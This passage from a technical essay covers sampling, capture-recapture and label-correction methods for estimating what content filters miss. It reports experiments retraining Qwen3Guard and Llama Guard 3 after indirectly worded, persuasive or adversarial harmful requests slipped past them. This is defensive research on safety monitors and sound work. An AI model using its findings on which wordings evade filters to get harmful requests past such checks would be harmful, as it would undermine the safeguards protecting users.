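where $s_j$ is a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ control how strongly views and risk raise an item's chance of selection. Pinterest sets both to 1, so doubling an item's views doubles its weight, and doubling its risk score very nearly does. The chance of drawing item $j$ on any one draw is $p_j = w_j/\sum_k w_k$.

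The small constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that keeps the chance of selection above zero for any item that somebody viewed, however low its score. Reweighting requires this. New items without a score get a stand-in value, such as the day's median. The floor can still be too small to be much use. Dobi and colleagues recommend setting it below the lowest score they observe, so a violation that the safety models score as harmless will be sampled very rarely and get an enormous weight when it is.

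After labelling the $m$ sampled items, the system computes the Hansen–Hurwitz ratio estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^m C_i Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{i=1}^m C_i/p_i}$$

Dividing by $p_i$ undoes the oversampling. An item with 100 times the usual chance of selection counts for a hundredth as much when drawn. The numerator estimates violating views and the denominator estimates all views, up to the same constant factor. If every message at the invented service has one recipient, $C_i$ is always 1, and $\hat\theta$ applied to the traffic the filter passed is the estimated share of that traffic that is harmful.

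Uneven weights come at a price, which the team tracks with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2}, \qquad a_i = \frac{C_i}{p_i}$$

With equal weights, the ESS is the actual number of labels. The invented split audit has 10,000 labels but an ESS of only about 5,100, even though its standard error was lower than that of 10,000 random labels. This is because the ESS reflects the precision lost to unequal weights but not the precision gained by finding more misses. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the share of violating items in the sample. In a simulation where the risk scores became much less informative, the sample contained fewer violations, so the confidence interval widened by 63% while the ESS stayed roughly the same.

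In production, using the risk scores multiplied the share of violating items in the sample by 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling by views alone. In a simulation with 300,000 items, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At $\gamma = 4$, a fifth of the sample was violating content, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at $\gamma = 1$ because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

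Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential, but its violations must be far more common than the misses at the invented service. In one area, the team typically labels 10,000 items a day and says it can detect a 5% relative change from one week to the next. The sample-size formula implies roughly 900 violating items in each day's sample, whereas the invented split audit finds 75. A service with very rare misses is unlikely to get the same precision from the same number of labels.

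When Pinterest updates the model that supplies the risk scores, it computes the estimate with both the old and new scores, a check that would work anywhere. The two estimates should agree within sampling error, since the scores affect only which items people or models review. Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which fits the idea that these reports are an unrepresentative sample of harm.

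Stratification and importance sampling can be combined. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (January 2026), Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the combination on six classification datasets. They set the number of labels in each stratum in proportion to its size, then sampled likely errors more often within each stratum. The table shows how much each method reduced the mean squared error of the estimate, relative to random sampling. A value of 6 means the method did about as well as a random sample with six times as many labels.

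| Dataset | Predictions that were wrong | Labels | Stratified only | Importance only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99% | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 18.88% | 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |

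The combination usually won, and it improved the breast cancer estimate, where importance sampling alone was worse than random. But with 80 labels on a smaller set of digits, importance sampling alone scored 3.44 and the combination scored 2.20. Methods that update their sampling as labels come in did better still on MNIST, reaching 10.31 with 100 labels and 12.82 with 1,400.

These gains may not carry over to a content filter's misses. Even the lowest error rate in the table is more than 20 times the invented filter's rate of missed cases. More importantly, importance sampling needs a score that is higher for the cases the classifier gets wrong. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro used signals such as the classifier's own uncertainty, which is reasonable when a model is uncertain about its errors. A filter with a blind spot is often confident about its misses. If it gives an indirect threat a score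 near zero, sampling by that score makes the threat one of the messages least likely to be drawn. A second model helps only to the extent that its blind spots differ from the filter's, and models often share blind spots.

### Counting what two channels both find

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A team can do the same with two discovery channels, and without labelling a large random sample. If the first channel finds $n_1$ misses, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ of these are the same messages, the capture-recapture estimate is

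$$\hat M = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The share of the second channel's finds that the first channel also found, $m/n_2$, should be close to the share of all misses that the first channel found.

At the invented service, user reports find 30 blunt misses and 20 indirect ones. Suppose a second channel finds 32 of each, including 24 of the blunt misses and 4 of the indirect ones that users reported.

| Invented example, one day | Found by reports | Found by second channel | Found by both | Estimate | True number |
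|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluntly worded | 30 | 32 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| Indirectly worded | 20 | 32 | 4 | 160 | 160 |
| All misses pooled | 50 | 64 | 28 | 114 | 200 |

The pooled estimate is 114 misses in total. The two channels have already found 86 different misses, so the team would conclude that only 28 remain. The true total is 200, so 114 remain. Estimating each kind of miss separately gives 40 and 160, which add up to the true total.

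The pooled figure is too low because both channels find blunt misses more easily than other misses. Half of the second channel's 64 finds are blunt, compared with a fifth of all misses. Reports catch 28 of the 64, or 44%, but only 25% of all misses, so reporting looks much more thorough than it is. This underestimate occurs whenever the channels are positively dependent, meaning that a miss found by one is more likely than average to be found by the other. Dependence of this kind makes the overlap $m$ larger than it would be by chance, which lowers the estimate because $m$ is in the denominator.

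Two classifiers make an especially bad pair. Of the 267 harmful responses in the comparison described earlier, Jev confidently passed 30 and Llama Guard 3 passed 29, with 15 in common. If the two models are treated as channels that find everything they don't confidently pass, Jev finds 237, Llama Guard 3 finds 238, and 223 of those are found by both. The formula gives a total of 253. The two models found 252 between them, so a team relying on the formula would conclude that about one harmful response had escaped both, when 15 had.

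Splitting by kind works perfectly in the invented example because the two channels are independent within each kind. Real indirect threats vary in how obvious they are, and both channels find the more obvious ones more easily, so even the separate estimates will tend to be low. The team also has to know which kinds to separate. If there were another 100 misses of a kind that neither channel ever finds, such as messages between willing buyers and sellers that the second model can't recognise either, the three left-hand columns would not change and the estimate would still be 200.

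Dependence can also push the estimate up. If the service deletes reported messages before the second channel runs, the two channels will rarely find the same messages, and the small overlap will make $\hat M$ too large. Sloppy matching of duplicate messages can make the estimate too high or too low.

Even when the channels are independent, the estimate is unreliable if few cases appear in both. The figure of 160 is based on four indirect misses that both channels found. By chance, there could easily have been two or six, and the estimate would have been 320 or 107.

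Random audits avoid the dependence problem because they sample cases independently of user reports. But an audit large enough to have a useful number of cases in common with the reports can already estimate the number of missed cases directly. Comparing the audit with the reports is then more useful for learning what share of each kind of harm users report.

### Correcting for wrong labels

So far every label has been right. In practice, a team that needs hundreds of thousands of labels will be tempted to get them from a language model, and a small error rate can then swamp the estimate. Suppose a model acting as judge has 90% sensitivity, so that it recognises 90% of the misses, and a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If it labels all the passed traffic at the invented service, it will report

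$$0.9 \times 200 + 0.001 \times 998{,}800 \approx 1{,}180$$

misses. About 1,000 of them are harmless, and the filter's recall would appear to be 40% instead of 80%.

When harm is rare, the judge's false alarms affect the estimate far more than its own misses do. If its sensitivity were 80%, it would report about 1,160 filter misses, which is hardly any change, but a false alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce the count to 280. The same is true of human reviewers. A reviewer who wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000 is very careful by most standards but would still add about 100 false alarms to the 200 real misses.

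If the team knows the judge's sensitivity $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, it can remove the bias. Writing $\theta^{(L)}$ for the harmful share according to the judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests, is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\theta^{(L)} - f}{r - f}$$

For the invented judge, this gives $(0.00118-0.001)/(0.9-0.001) \approx 0.0002$, or 200 misses. The correction assumes that $r$ and $f$ are the same for the traffic under study as for the messages the team used to measure them.

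The team has to estimate both rates, and that adds uncertainty of its own:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\text{Var}(\theta^{(L)}) + \hat\theta^2\,\text{Var}(r) + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\text{Var}(f)}{(r-f)^2}$$

When harm is rare, the last term in the numerator dominates. If reviewers check the judge on 10,000 harmless messages and find 10 false alarms, the corrected estimate is still uncertain by about 690 misses either way when the true number is 200, even though that validation set is decent by ordinary standards. To reduce the uncertainty to 40 misses, or 20%, they would have to check about 750,000 harmless messages from the day's traffic. A plain random audit by the same reviewers would need only 324,000 labels, so at this prevalence the correction is right in theory but takes more labels than doing without the judge.

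Having people check only the messages the judge flags would take much less work. Reviewers would read about 1,180 messages and confirm 180 as misses, which removes the false alarms. They could then divide 180 by the judge's sensitivity of 90% to estimate a total of 200 misses. But the 90% may be wrong, because measuring it requires a representative sample of misses and the known misses aren't one. If the real sensitivity were 60%, the same 180 confirmed misses would mean a total of 300.

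A judge's count of misses is also more reliable in some parts of the traffic than in others. The top 1% of messages by score contains 150 misses among 9,990 messages, and the invented judge would report about 145, which is close enough for most purposes. In the rest of the traffic, it would report about 1,034 misses when there are only 50. So it would make sense to let the judge label the top 1% and have human reviewers label the rest.

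That assumes the judge's error rates are the same everywhere, which they often aren't. In *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020) used automatic labels to look for duplicates among billions of pairs of questions. They checked by hand 100 pairs that their model had called duplicates but the automatic labels had not. The automatic label was right for 72% of the pairs with similar wording and 92% of the others. Using the hand labels raised their estimate of the model's precision from 8.2% to 9.5%.

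Wei and colleagues argue that an unbiased estimate for legal reporting needs human labels, because classifiers make errors. Pinterest, however, uses a language model for its daily labels, which it says reduced the cost more than tenfold. Before relying on the model in a new policy area, the team compares its results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Afterwards, human reviewers label a random part of each day's sample, drawn with the same known probabilities as the rest, so that the measured error rates apply to the content that counts most in the estimate. Pinterest reports the uncorrected figure by default, but applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's bias relative to human labels approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. At the invented service, the false alarm rate would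 be 85% of the measured prevalence, well above Pinterest's threshold.

When Pinterest's policy experts review the model's false alarms, they usually find borderline content rather than anything plainly innocent. A platform could reasonably care about that content too, but an estimate that includes it covers more than violations of the written policy, so the platform can't use it as $M$ to calculate recall.

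### Legal document review and the Digital Services Act

Lawyers face a similar problem when a court case requires them to hand over every relevant document from a huge collection. A classifier ranks the documents, reviewers read the promising ones, and the rest go unread. To check for missed documents, the legal team can label a random sample of the unread ones. The share that is relevant is called elusion. For a content filter, the equivalent is the share of passed traffic that is harmful.

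A filter can have low elusion and still miss most of the harmful messages. At the invented service, elusion is 0.02%, and recall is 80% because the filter caught 800 harmful messages and missed 200. If it had caught only 50 and missed the same 200, elusion would still be 0.02%, but recall would be 20%. The legal team likewise has to compare the relevant documents it discarded with those it found.

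Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *TAR on Social Media*, applied legal review methods to two collections of abusive online comments and reported savings of 20% to 55% in the cost of finding 80% of the abuse. They note that a real project would estimate recall from a labelled random sample, but in their experiments they calculated it from the known labels. That was fair for comparing methods, since the sample would add the same cost to each, but it overstates the savings when the target is rare. The rarest category in their Wikipedia collection made up 0.18% of 115,737 comments, so a random sample would need nearly 28,000 comments to contain 50 examples.

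Platforms have a legal reason to publish figures like these, because the Digital Services Act requires them to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) made common templates compulsory for these reports from 1 July 2025. The largest platforms report every six months and most other services once a year, within two months of the end of each reporting period. The first six-month reports on the new templates covered the second half of 2025, and the first full year for smaller services is 2026.

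The European Commission's numerical template has a section on automated moderation and "indicators of accuracy", but that heading doesn't specify which measure a platform should use. Wei and colleagues noted that a preparatory draft asked only for an "accuracy rate" and an "error rate". On a literal reading, the invented team could report an error rate of 0.04% for a filter that misses a fifth of the harm. Wei and colleagues also suggest that platforms could measure recall over everything visible or only over what users have reported. The second option would be far cheaper but would leave out the kinds of harm that users don't report.

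To show that recall reporting is feasible, they estimated recall, the share of personal attacks that moderators had removed, for six Reddit forums in December 2022. They labelled 400 visible comments from each forum, 50 from each of eight strata. The estimates ranged from 10% in r/politics to 84% in r/legaladvice. They couldn't read the removed comments, so they counted every removal as a correctly removed attack, which makes the estimates upper bounds. The published confidence intervals are also too narrow. For r/legaladvice, the paper gives a prevalence of 1.5%, which is six attacks in 400 comments, with an interval of 1.25% to 1.75%. By the paper's own sample-size calculation, that precision would require about 5,000 labels. With 400, the interval should be roughly 0.5% to 2.5%, and recall could be from 75% to 94%, even if every removal was correct.

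## What a classifier learns from the cases its predecessor missed

A new classifier trained on the cases an old filter missed learns about that filter as well as about harm. Statisticians have worked out exactly what it learns for one way of picking the training examples.

### A correction to the old filter

Most examples in a large labelled data set are too obvious to teach a classifier much. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, proposed saving computing time by using an existing model to pick out the surprising examples and training the next model mainly on those. They suggest that a team that refits its model daily could use yesterday's model for this, which is close to what happens when a team retrains a filter.

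Write $p(x)$ for the old filter's estimate of the probability that a message with content $x$ is harmful, and $q(x)$ for the true probability. The method keeps each harmful message with probability $1-p(x)$ and each harmless one with probability $p(x)$. A harmful message that the old filter scored at 0.02 almost always stays in, and one that it scored at 0.95 usually drops out. Among the messages that remain, the odds that a message with content $x$ is harmful are

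$$\frac{q(x)\,(1-p(x))}{(1-q(x))\,p(x)}$$

The log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of that probability divided by its complement, so 0.5 has log-odds of 0 and 0.95 has log-odds of about 2.94. Taking the logarithm of the expression above gives

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{q(x)}{1-q(x)}}_{\text{true log-odds}}\;-\;\underbrace{\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}}_{\text{old filter's log-odds}}$$

A model fitted to this sample therefore estimates how far off the old filter's scores were. Suppose the old filter correctly scores 100 blunt messages at 0.95, so 95 are harmful. On average, the sample keeps 4.75 of the 95 harmful messages and 4.75 of the 5 harmless ones. Because the sampled messages are evenly split, the new model gives messages like these a score of 0.5, which means only that the old filter's estimate needs no correction. Adding the new model's log-odds of 0 to the old filter's log-odds of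 2.94 restores the score of 0.95.

| Invented kind of message | Old filter's score | True probability of harm | New model alone | Log-odds added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.001 |
| Possible indirect threat | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Joke with a violent word | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The new model would work badly as a filter on its own. It gives an open threat and a chat about dinner the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Adding its score to the old filter's log-odds fixes both the old filter's blind spot and its false alarms on jokes.

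Choosing examples by their label alone does much less damage. If a team keeps every harmful message and a random 1% of the harmless ones, the odds of harm go up a hundredfold for every kind of message, which adds 4.6 to every log-odds. The order of the scores stays the same, and the team can subtract the 4.6 afterwards. *Ignoring Non-ignorable Missingness* shows that in logistic regression, where the log-odds is a weighted sum of features, only the constant term changes. The order is no longer preserved when the chance of selection also depends on the old score.

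Mathematical results also support collecting errors. If the model has the right form and the old filter is a good estimate from separate data, then in large samples the estimates from the reduced sample have exactly twice the variance of those from the full data set. This holds even when the reduced sample is a tiny fraction of the full data. Multiplying the chances of selection by five cuts the extra variance from 100% to 20% and requires only about three times as many examples.

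But Fithian and Hastie start with a label on every example and then discard most of them. A filter team can't draw this sample because it has no labels for most of its passed traffic. Among the filter's errors, it has labels for the known misses and the false alarms. Suppose the invented team found all 200 of the day's misses and trained a model from scratch on those and the 200 false alarms. All the training messages above the old threshold would be harmless, and all those below it would be harmful. The new model could get all 400 right by reversing the old filter's decisions. On live traffic, it would then pass all 800 harmful messages that the old filter caught and flag 998,800 harmless ones. Adding the old score back wouldn't help, because the correction on either side of the threshold is infinite. Fithian and Hastie avoid this because their sample keeps some of the examples that the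 old model got right.

The way a sample is chosen can also change what a model learns if the model is too simple for the data. In their made-up example, oatmeal raises the risk of a rare disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. A model too simple to represent that difference estimates from the whole population that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4. From a sample with equal numbers of sick and healthy people, the same model estimates 0.44, which makes oatmeal look protective. Sampling by the old model's errors removes this problem if the old model is already close to the best fit that such a simple model can achieve, but a filter with a blind spot may well not be that close. Large neural classifiers are far more flexible than logistic regression, so the problem probably affects them less.

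### Boosting keeps the earlier models

Boosting, a family of methods from the 1990s, trains a series of classifiers on the errors of earlier ones and combines them all. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) describes the best-known version, AdaBoost, which gives every training example a weight and raises the weights of those that the latest classifier got wrong. If that classifier's weighted error rate is $e$, AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each error by $(1-e)/e$, which is 4 when the error rate is 20%. The errors then carry half the total weight, so the classifier does no better than chance on the reweighted data. The old filter was in the same position above. To do better than chance, the next classifier has to learn something that the latest one did not.

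The final decision is the sign of a weighted sum over all $M$ classifiers,

$$F(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} c_m f_m(x),\qquad c_m=\log\frac{1-e_m}{e_m}$$

where $f_m(x)$ is $+1$ or $-1$. Friedman and colleagues showed that AdaBoost amounts to building up the log-odds of a logistic model one term at a time (apart from a factor of two). Each new classifier corrects the sum so far, and the earlier terms stay in it.

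Even the first boosting procedure, which Robert Schapire published in 1990, didn't train on errors alone. Its second classifier learns from a fresh sample, exactly half of which the first classifier gets wrong. The third learns from examples where the first two disagree, and the procedure combines all three by vote.

Boosting trains each new model on the errors of the earlier ones and adds all their outputs together. A team that trains a new filter on the old one's errors and then switches the old one off skips the second step. It could keep both filters running and add their log-odds, but after several rounds it would have many models to run and maintain. Most teams will want a single replacement, which has to relearn how to handle the cases the old filter got right. Starting from the old filter's weights helps, but a training set made of misses contains none of those cases, so training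 can still make the new filter worse at them.

AdaBoost also gives too much weight to mislabeled examples, which is a concern when training on reported misses. A harmless message labeled harmful keeps counting as an error, so its weight keeps growing. In the human audit of the moderation model Jev, most of the apparent misses turned out to be harmless, and a method that concentrates on errors would focus on those.

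### Gaps and false patterns in the passed traffic

A more cautious team might train on known misses and a random sample of harmless messages that the old classifier passed. This gives the new model examples of both labels below the old threshold, but none from above it.

Suppose the old filter flags every message containing the word "bomb". The passed traffic then has no such messages, so a classifier trained only on that traffic can't learn whether the word makes harm more likely. In a logistic regression trained from scratch with the usual penalty on large weights, the weight for "bomb" would stay at zero. If the new filter then replaced the old one, it might miss a bomb threat that the old filter had always caught, a lost detection, because the threat's other words seemed harmless. Statisticians call this gap missing support, and reweighting the passed traffic can't fill it. The team needs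 examples from the flagged traffic, including false alarms as well as confirmed threats, since otherwise "bomb" would appear only in harmful messages.

A subtler problem arises when the filter responds to combinations of features. In an invented set of 400 harmful messages, separate from the service's daily totals, half contain a violent word and half name a place, and the two features are independent. One filter flags only messages with both features. Another flags half of the messages for the violent word and, separately, half for the place.

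| Invented harmful messages | All | Missed by the filter for combinations | Missed by the filter for single features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent word and place | 100 | 0 | 25 |
| Violent word only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Place only | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Before filtering, half of the messages with a violent word name a place, and so do half of those without one. Among the first filter's misses, none of the messages with a violent word name a place, but half of the others do, so the two features now look mutually exclusive. This is Berkson's paradox, also called collider bias, which is known in medicine from studies that recruit only hospital patients.

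The second filter catches more messages and creates no such pattern. A third of its misses with a violent word name a place (25 of 75), as do a third of those without one (50 of 150). To see why, write $s_{11}$ for the share of messages with both features that pass, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ for the shares with only one, and $s_{00}$ for the share with neither. The odds ratio, which is 1 when two features are unrelated, changes according to

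$$\text{OR}_{\text{missed}} = \text{OR}_{\text{all}}\times\frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}}$$

The fraction is $0.25\times 1/(0.5\times 0.5)=1$ for the second filter and 0 for the first. A filter that flagged 90% of messages with either feature or both would give $0.1\times 1/(0.1\times 0.1)=10$, and the features would look strongly linked among its misses.

*Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) found the same pattern in simulations. The bias grew linearly with the interaction, which here is the logarithm of that fraction. For a given interaction, the bias was the same whether 10% or 90% of the cases got through, so a filter with high recall isn't necessarily safer in this respect. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) gives conditions under which researchers can tell the direction of the bias. If both features push selection in the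 same direction and their interaction is zero or negative, the odds ratio among the selected cases is at or below the true one. The first filter meets those conditions, so a team that knew how it worked could tell that the filter's misses understate the link between violent words and places.

Whether a classifier learns the false pattern depends largely on where its harmless examples come from. If they come from the same passed traffic, the old filter has removed harmful and harmless messages with the same wording alike, so the remaining messages still give the right probability of harm for each wording. (This assumes that the discovery channel doesn't favour some wordings over others, which user reports usually do.) If the harmless examples come from all traffic, or from a public collection of chats, the filter has removed messages only from the harmful examples. The harmful messages with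 a violent word and a place are missing, but a photographer's message about shooting a wedding at a named hotel is present. A flexible classifier can then learn that the combination means the message is harmless, even though the old filter flagged the combination because it was dangerous.

People can make the same mistake. Someone who reads the misses and notices that the violent threats among them never mention a place may write labelling guidelines or invent extra training examples that fit this pattern.

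### A style that appears under only one label

Even when the training data includes every wording, its labels can mislead a classifier. In shortcut learning, the classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has little to do with what the label means. Training on missed cases makes this more likely because many of them share a style that the old filter tended to miss. At the invented service, 80% of all misses are indirect, as are 40% of the misses that users report. If the harmless training messages are mostly plain, direct chat, then indirectness is a strong predictor of the harmful label.

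Karne found that existing filters were weak on indirectly worded requests, and also tried to fix this by retraining. The main experiment used Qwen3Guard. Karne measured how the filter's internal activations changed, on average, from the indirect to the blunt version of the same request. Adding half of that change while the filter processed indirect requests that the chatbot had answered raised the share it flagged from 26% to 91%, with no change to the text. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. But adding half of the average change computed only from harmless prompts raised the share to 70%, so the filter was treating bluntness itself as a sign of harm, which seems to be why it missed indirect requests.

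For the retraining, Karne split the 647 harmful requests into 450 for training and 197 for testing, keeping all versions of a request in the same set. Each run started from the released filter and trained a small set of added weights on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Karne then reset the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 1%, as in the earlier tests. The figures below are averages over three runs.

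The first column of results gives recall on 105 indirect test requests that the chatbot answered. The second is based on 88 test requests that the chatbot refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one. It gives the share that got past the filter in a version the chatbot answered. The next columns give false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts in indirect wording and on XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The last three columns give recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts, on the subsets that use persuasion, and on the subsets that use adversarial tricks.

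| Training data for Qwen3Guard | Recall | Passed | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, XSTest | Recall, 24 other sets | Persuasion | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (released filter) | 24% | 78% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% | 68% |
| Original requests, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 57% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% | 57% |
| The same, plus over-refusal prompts | 4% | 99% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% | 27% |
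| Requests in three wordings, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 0% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% | 77% |
| Requests and harmless prompts, both in three wordings | 89% | 6% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% | 69% |
| The same, plus over-refusal prompts | 91% | 5% | 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% | 44% |
| Both in three wordings, plus matched negatives and distillation | 88% | 8% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% | 74% |

Only 14 of the 647 original requests were worded indirectly, so training on the originals taught the filter little about indirect wording, and recall rose only to 42%. Training on indirect, direct and blunt rewrites of each request raised recall to 98%. But the new filter also flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts when they were worded indirectly, compared with 0.7% of the same prompts as users had written them. Karne concludes that the filter had learned to treat indirect wording as unsafe because all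 the indirect examples in its training data were labelled harmful.

Another explanation is that the filter had learned to recognise machine-written text. A language model wrote nearly all of the indirect requests, while the harmless training prompts in this run came directly from real users. The indirect test prompts were also machine-written, so the 16.1% result doesn't distinguish between the two shortcuts. Both shortcuts arise when a style appears under only one label, and the same remedy works for both.

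The remedy was to rewrite the harmless prompts in the same three wordings. False alarms on indirect prompts fell to 1.1%, and recall stayed at 89%. The released filter could not have matched this with a looser threshold, because it caught only 68% of the same requests even at a 10% false alarm rate.

### Negatives that made the filter worse

Training on harmful requests also made the filter more likely to flag harmless requests that contain alarming words. The false alarm rate on XSTest was 0.4% for the released filter and between 8% and 14% for the first five retrained versions in the table. An obvious fix is to add hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne took 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection for testing whether chatbots refuse too much.

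When Karne added OR-Bench prompts to the original requests, recall on indirect requests fell to 4%, and the filter caught none of the persuasion prompts. OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect and close to harmful subjects, and all are labeled safe. The training set had almost no indirect harmful requests, so the filter learned to treat indirect wording as harmless.

In the version with both kinds of text in three wordings, the same addition raised recall on indirect test requests slightly, from 89% to 91%. But recall on persuasion prompts fell from 36% to 4%, and the average over the 24 other sets returned to that of the released filter. A test on indirect requests alone would not have shown this damage. False alarms on XSTest, the original complaint, fell by only about a point. (The paper gives false alarms on indirect prompts for this version as 2.1% in one table and 1.6% in another, which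 doesn't affect the comparison.)

Matched negatives worked better. Karne generated 450 safe requests containing alarming words and rewrote them in the same three wordings, so that those words appeared in examples labeled safe at every level of directness. When these were added to the both-sided training data, false alarms on XSTest fell from 9.4% to 6.8%, and recall was 90%. Using 1,500 such requests instead of 450 brought no further gain.

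The matched negatives could not replace ordinary harmless text. In one run, they were the only harmless examples in the training data, and this choice created another case of missing support. The filter's false alarm rate on XSTest was only 0.3%, but it gave scores near 1 to between 7% and 11% of ordinary prompts. Keeping false alarms at 1% required raising the threshold to 0.9995, which reduced recall to 40%.

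In the last row of the table, the training also includes a penalty for moving away from the old filter on harmless examples, a technique called distillation. For training example $i$, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log P_{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x_i)+w\,h_i\sum_k s_{ik}\log\frac{s_{ik}}{t_{ik}}$$

$h_i$ is 1 for harmless examples and 0 for harmful ones, and $k$ runs over Qwen3Guard's three verdicts: safe, unsafe and controversial. The new filter gives verdict $k$ probability $s_{ik}$, and the old one gave it $t_{ik}$. The sum is zero when these probabilities match and grows as they move apart. The weight $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. Like adding the old log-odds back, the penalty preserves some of what the old filter learned, but it doesn't require keeping the old filter running. Harmful examples carry no penalty, so the new filter's verdicts on them can differ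 freely from the old one's.

False alarms on XSTest fell to 4.8%. It's unclear how much the penalty contributed, because with only 250 questions, the 95% intervals with and without it (2.6% to 7.5% and 4.3% to 9.7%) overlap a good deal. Changing $w$ from 0.3 to 10 made little difference. Compared with the both-sided version that had neither addition, adversarial recall rose from 69% to 74%, but persuasion recall fell from 36% to 23%. The simpler version might therefore be better for a service where persuasive requests are a bigger concern than complaints from programmers.

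The main pattern was stronger for Llama Guard 3. Training on harmful requests in three wordings raised recall from 5% to 99%, but the filter then flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Rewriting the harmless prompts as well cut those false alarms to 1.3% and lowered recall to 91%. Alarming words were a bigger problem for this filter. It flagged 30% of XSTest after that training, and still flagged 13% with the matched negatives and the penalty.

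*Shieldstral* (2026) puts the same text under both labels in another way. Its classifier receives a message together with a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the text encourages physical violence. In the training data, a message about setting a building on fire while people sleep is labelled "yes" when paired with a question about violence and "no" when paired with a question about a neighbouring category. Since the message is identical, the classifier can't use its style to predict the label. This should help a filter tell one kind of harm from another. It helps the invented team less, because they need to separate indirect threats from indirect chat, and a violent message remains harmful whichever question accompanies it.

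### What benchmark requests leave untested

Karne's 450 training requests came from public benchmarks, not from a set of requests that one filter had missed. At the 1% threshold, the released Qwen3Guard already flagged 89% of the direct versions and 99% of the blunt ones. The filter could therefore already catch much of the harmful training text, and including that text probably helped the retrained filter retain what it had already learned.

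A training set of real misses would lack most of that material. The invented team's known misses include 30 blunt threats a day, but these are atypical, because the filter catches 95% of blunt threats. If the team also added its false alarms as harmless examples, blunt wording might appear more often under the safe label than under the harmful one. The experiment is good evidence that a style found mainly under one label becomes a shortcut, and that including the style under both labels largely removes the shortcut. It doesn't test what happens to blunt threats when the harmful examples are nearly all misses. The version trained on the originals caught 57% of adversarial prompts, down from 68% before retraining, even though its training set was full of direct and blunt requests.

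## Building the retraining set and correcting for how it was selected

The hypothetical team has labels from reviewed flags, a random audit, user reports and perhaps paid testers. If it trains on all of them mixed together, the new filter will partly learn how each source's messages were selected. The team can limit this, but it has to start before training.

### Record how the team found each message

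For every example, the team should store the channel that found it, the probability that the channel would select it, the filter's score, the threshold in force and the version of each model involved. These details are hard to reconstruct later. For example, once a new filter is running, nobody can tell which messages the old one would have passed unless the team kept the scores or the old model.

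| Invented example, one day | Messages labelled | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100% | 1 |
| Audit, top 1% by the second model's score | 5,000 of 9,990 | 50% | 2 |
| Audit, all other passed traffic | 5,000 of 989,010 | 0.5% | 198 |
| User reports | 100 | Unknown | None |
| Paid testers' attacks | Varies | Not drawn from traffic | None |

The team can train on user reports and testers' attacks but can't use them to estimate how common each kind of harm is.

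A message can also come from both the audit and user reports. An indirect threat in the top 1% has a 50% chance of being selected for the audit. If users report 12.5% of indirect misses, and reports are unrelated to the audit, the chance of finding the threat through at least one channel is $1-0.5\times0.875$, or about 56%, so its weight is about 1.8. Entering it once from the audit with a weight of 2 and again from the reports with a weight of 8 would greatly exaggerate how common such threats are.

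Labels need checking too. Markov and colleagues regularly split OpenAI's training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They listed the examples where a model disagreed with the label, and auditors reread a random sample of the list. If more than 30% of the labels in the sample were wrong, they sent the whole list back for relabelling. A team with many known misses can expect a long list, because a model trained mostly on ordinary messages will disagree with many correct labels on indirect threats. Deleting every disputed example would therefore remove many of the real misses.

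### Keep part of the labelling random

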